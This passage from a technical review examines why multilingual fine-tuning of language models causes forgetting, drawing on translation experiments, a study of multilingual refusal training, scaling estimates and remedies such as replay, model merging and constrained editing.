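Translation allows a more precise test because researchers can check each direction separately. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, tuned models to translate between English and a few other languages, then tested directions missing from the training data. Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of earlier abilities during new training.

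Liu and Niehues found that most models forgot little after tuning on 117,000 sentence pairs in five languages. But after tuning on 54 million pairs in Javanese, Malay and Tagalog, models built only for translation scored close to zero in some untrained directions. The two datasets also differed in quality, so to isolate the effect of size, they drew samples of different sizes from the larger one. Performance hardly changed at 12,000 sentences per language pair, began to fall at 120,000, especially when translating into an untrained language, and fell severely at 1.2 million. Larger models forgot less. LoRA, which trains only added weights, did not clearly reduce forgetting.

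How the researchers told the model which language to write in also mattered. They tuned the smallest Qwen 2.5 model on the same translations using either plain instructions, such as "translate from English to Malay", or a code for each language. They then tested translation into Indonesian, which was not in the data, using COMET, an automatic quality score. The average score rose from 64.0 to 65.3 with instructions but fell to 60.9 with codes.

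Some of the forgetting was a failure to write in the right language. Llama 3 8B had learned to translate German into English and English into Czech, but had no German–Czech examples. Since German had always been translated into English in training, the model tended to write English when asked for Czech. Across 20 such directions, the share of translations in the right language fell from 85.1% to 22.1%, and the COMET score fell from 63.8 to 57.2. When Liu and Niehues wrote the instructions in the target language instead, 82.0% of translations were in the right language and the score rose to 70.9. The model had not lost its Czech, so fixing this kind of loss requires a clearer signal about the output language rather than more Czech text.

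### Refusal training and general ability

A model can also get worse at writing while keeping its test scores. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used DPO to teach Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests. They started from versions that had lost this behaviour and trained on different mixes of 12 European languages. To check general ability, they used Global MMLU, a multilingual exam, and had a language model rate the linguistic correctness of short texts from 1 to 5.

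Their low-resource group was Czech, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian. This is a broad use of the term, since Chen and Jumelet put Polish in their top resource tier.

| Training languages | Global MMLU, 8B | Global MMLU, 70B | Low-resource correctness, 8B | Low-resource correctness, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.4% | 73.0% | 2.05 | 4.15 |
| All 12 | 52.0% | 72.7% | 1.71 | 3.31 |
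| Six high-resource | 52.3% | 72.7% | 1.59 | 3.55 |
| English only | 52.4% | 72.9% | 1.14 | 3.48 |
| All except English | 52.2% | 72.9% | 1.63 | 3.71 |

Exam scores hardly changed, and no language lost more than 0.8 points. Correctness in the low-resource languages fell with every training mix. In the 8B model, it fell more than in the high-resource languages, where the average went from 3.76 to between 3.32 and 3.95. The 8B model did worst after English-only training, perhaps partly because it answered in the user's language less often. On the refusal test, its share of replies in the right language fell from 84% to under half in the low-resource group. The 70B model nearly always replied in the right language, but its correctness also fell.

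The results for fluency are less reliable. Krasnodębska and colleagues report larger losses in low-resource languages at 8B, but their published averages for these languages rise from 2.04 to about 2.5 with three of the four mixes. Without English, fluency at 8B appears to fall from 2.04 to 1.09 in low-resource languages and from 4.31 to 3.52 in high-resource ones. But several columns of fluency scores are identical to columns of correctness scores, including the starting model's scores in all six low-resource languages. At least one set is probably a copying error, so the size of the 8B correctness loss is also uncertain. Leaving out English had a negligible effect on exam scores, but its effect on writing quality remains unclear because the study used only 50 prompts per language and one judge.

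### Four causes of a loss

Researchers often use "interference" for any loss in multilingual training. At least four different problems can cause one, and they call for different remedies:

| Cause | Observation that would single it out | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | With the same data per language, a small model gets worse as languages are added but a larger one does not | A larger model |
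| Fixed data budget | The loss disappears when the developer restores the displaced examples and keeps the new languages | Added data |
| Conflicting gradients | Removing conflicts helps, although the data and the balance of languages stay the same | Filtered examples or altered updates |
| Overwriting by poor or off-policy data | Training on one language alone also causes the loss, and better answers or the model's own answers reduce it | Better data, replay or limited updates |

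The clearest sign of limited capacity in tuning is the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model that declined after four or five languages in Dhaliwal and colleagues' experiments, while larger models did not. Longpre and colleagues estimated the cost of capacity in pretraining by fitting the loss in each language to

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the amount of text per language. $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of scale would remove, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The positive power of $K$ in the middle term means that more languages need a larger model. The small negative power in the last term means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the languages help each other.

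By this estimate, a developer who wants to cover four times as many languages without any loss needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, or about a third less text per language. The increase in model size is fairly small, and it may be smaller still in tuning, where the model has usually seen the languages before. It also does not justify starting again with a single-language model. In 2-billion-parameter models, training a multilingual model further gave better results than training from scratch until the run reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few low-resource languages have anywhere near that much text.

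A developer who needs a small model can instead divide the languages among several versions. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3.35-billion-parameter model for 70 languages. The researchers tuned one version on all regions and others on groups of regions, then merged each regional version with the global one by combining their weights. In translation from English, the regional models beat the global one by an average of 1.7 points in African languages and 5.5 in South Asian ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. But two of the three regional models had no African languages in their regional data, and they did significantly worse in those languages even after merging.

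The global version shows that a small model can perform more evenly across languages. On school maths, it scored 52.8% across 35 languages, below the 55.4% of the slightly larger Gemma 3 4B, but 39.2% in African languages, compared with Gemma's 17.6%.

English performance dropped when Dang and colleagues used DPO, probably because a fixed data budget left fewer English examples, and it recovered when they restored those examples. More recent experiments by Dhaliwal and colleagues also support adding data, since English usually improved when they kept all the English examples and added another language. For languages without data of their own, Salamanca and colleagues translated prompts, had three larger models answer them in the target language, and used one of the three to combine the best parts of the answers. But added data mainly protects the languages it covers. In Liu and Niehues' experiments,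 training on more sentences in some languages led to larger losses in the others.

Hoang and colleagues' comparison with balanced batches is the best test for conflicting gradients, because only the update rule changed. For preference data, filtering is the more practical remedy. In the Gemma experiments, the gradient filter lengthened training by only about 10%.

Training can overwrite a model's existing abilities even when languages don't conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that supervised tuning on translated answers lowered scores even in the languages of the training data, while DPO on the model's own answers did little harm. Dobler and colleagues also used on-policy data, training Qwen3 models on their own answers with GRPO, but the models still lost much of their ability in hard maths. The narrow range of tasks may have caused this loss, and replay, which mixes examples of earlier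 tasks into the new training data, would be the natural remedy to try.

Limiting the updates can also help, provided the limit protects what the model has already learned. LoRA limits the form of an update but not which abilities it disturbs, which may be why it did not prevent forgetting in translation. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) uses a more targeted method to insert individual facts into Llama 3 8B in six languages. It restricts each new edit to directions that leave earlier edits undisturbed. Editing in all six languages instead of one lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 15.2 points with an existing method, and by 0.2 to 9.3 points with the restricted version. Nobody has yet shown that the same restriction works for instruction tuning, which changes far more of a model's behaviour than inserting facts does.

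Developers can also do less tuning. To avoid forgetting, Salamanca and colleagues kept preference training to a minimum, using it mostly to teach the model its name and languages and to maintain safety. They did not publish a version with heavier preference training, so it is unclear how much forgetting the lighter training prevented.
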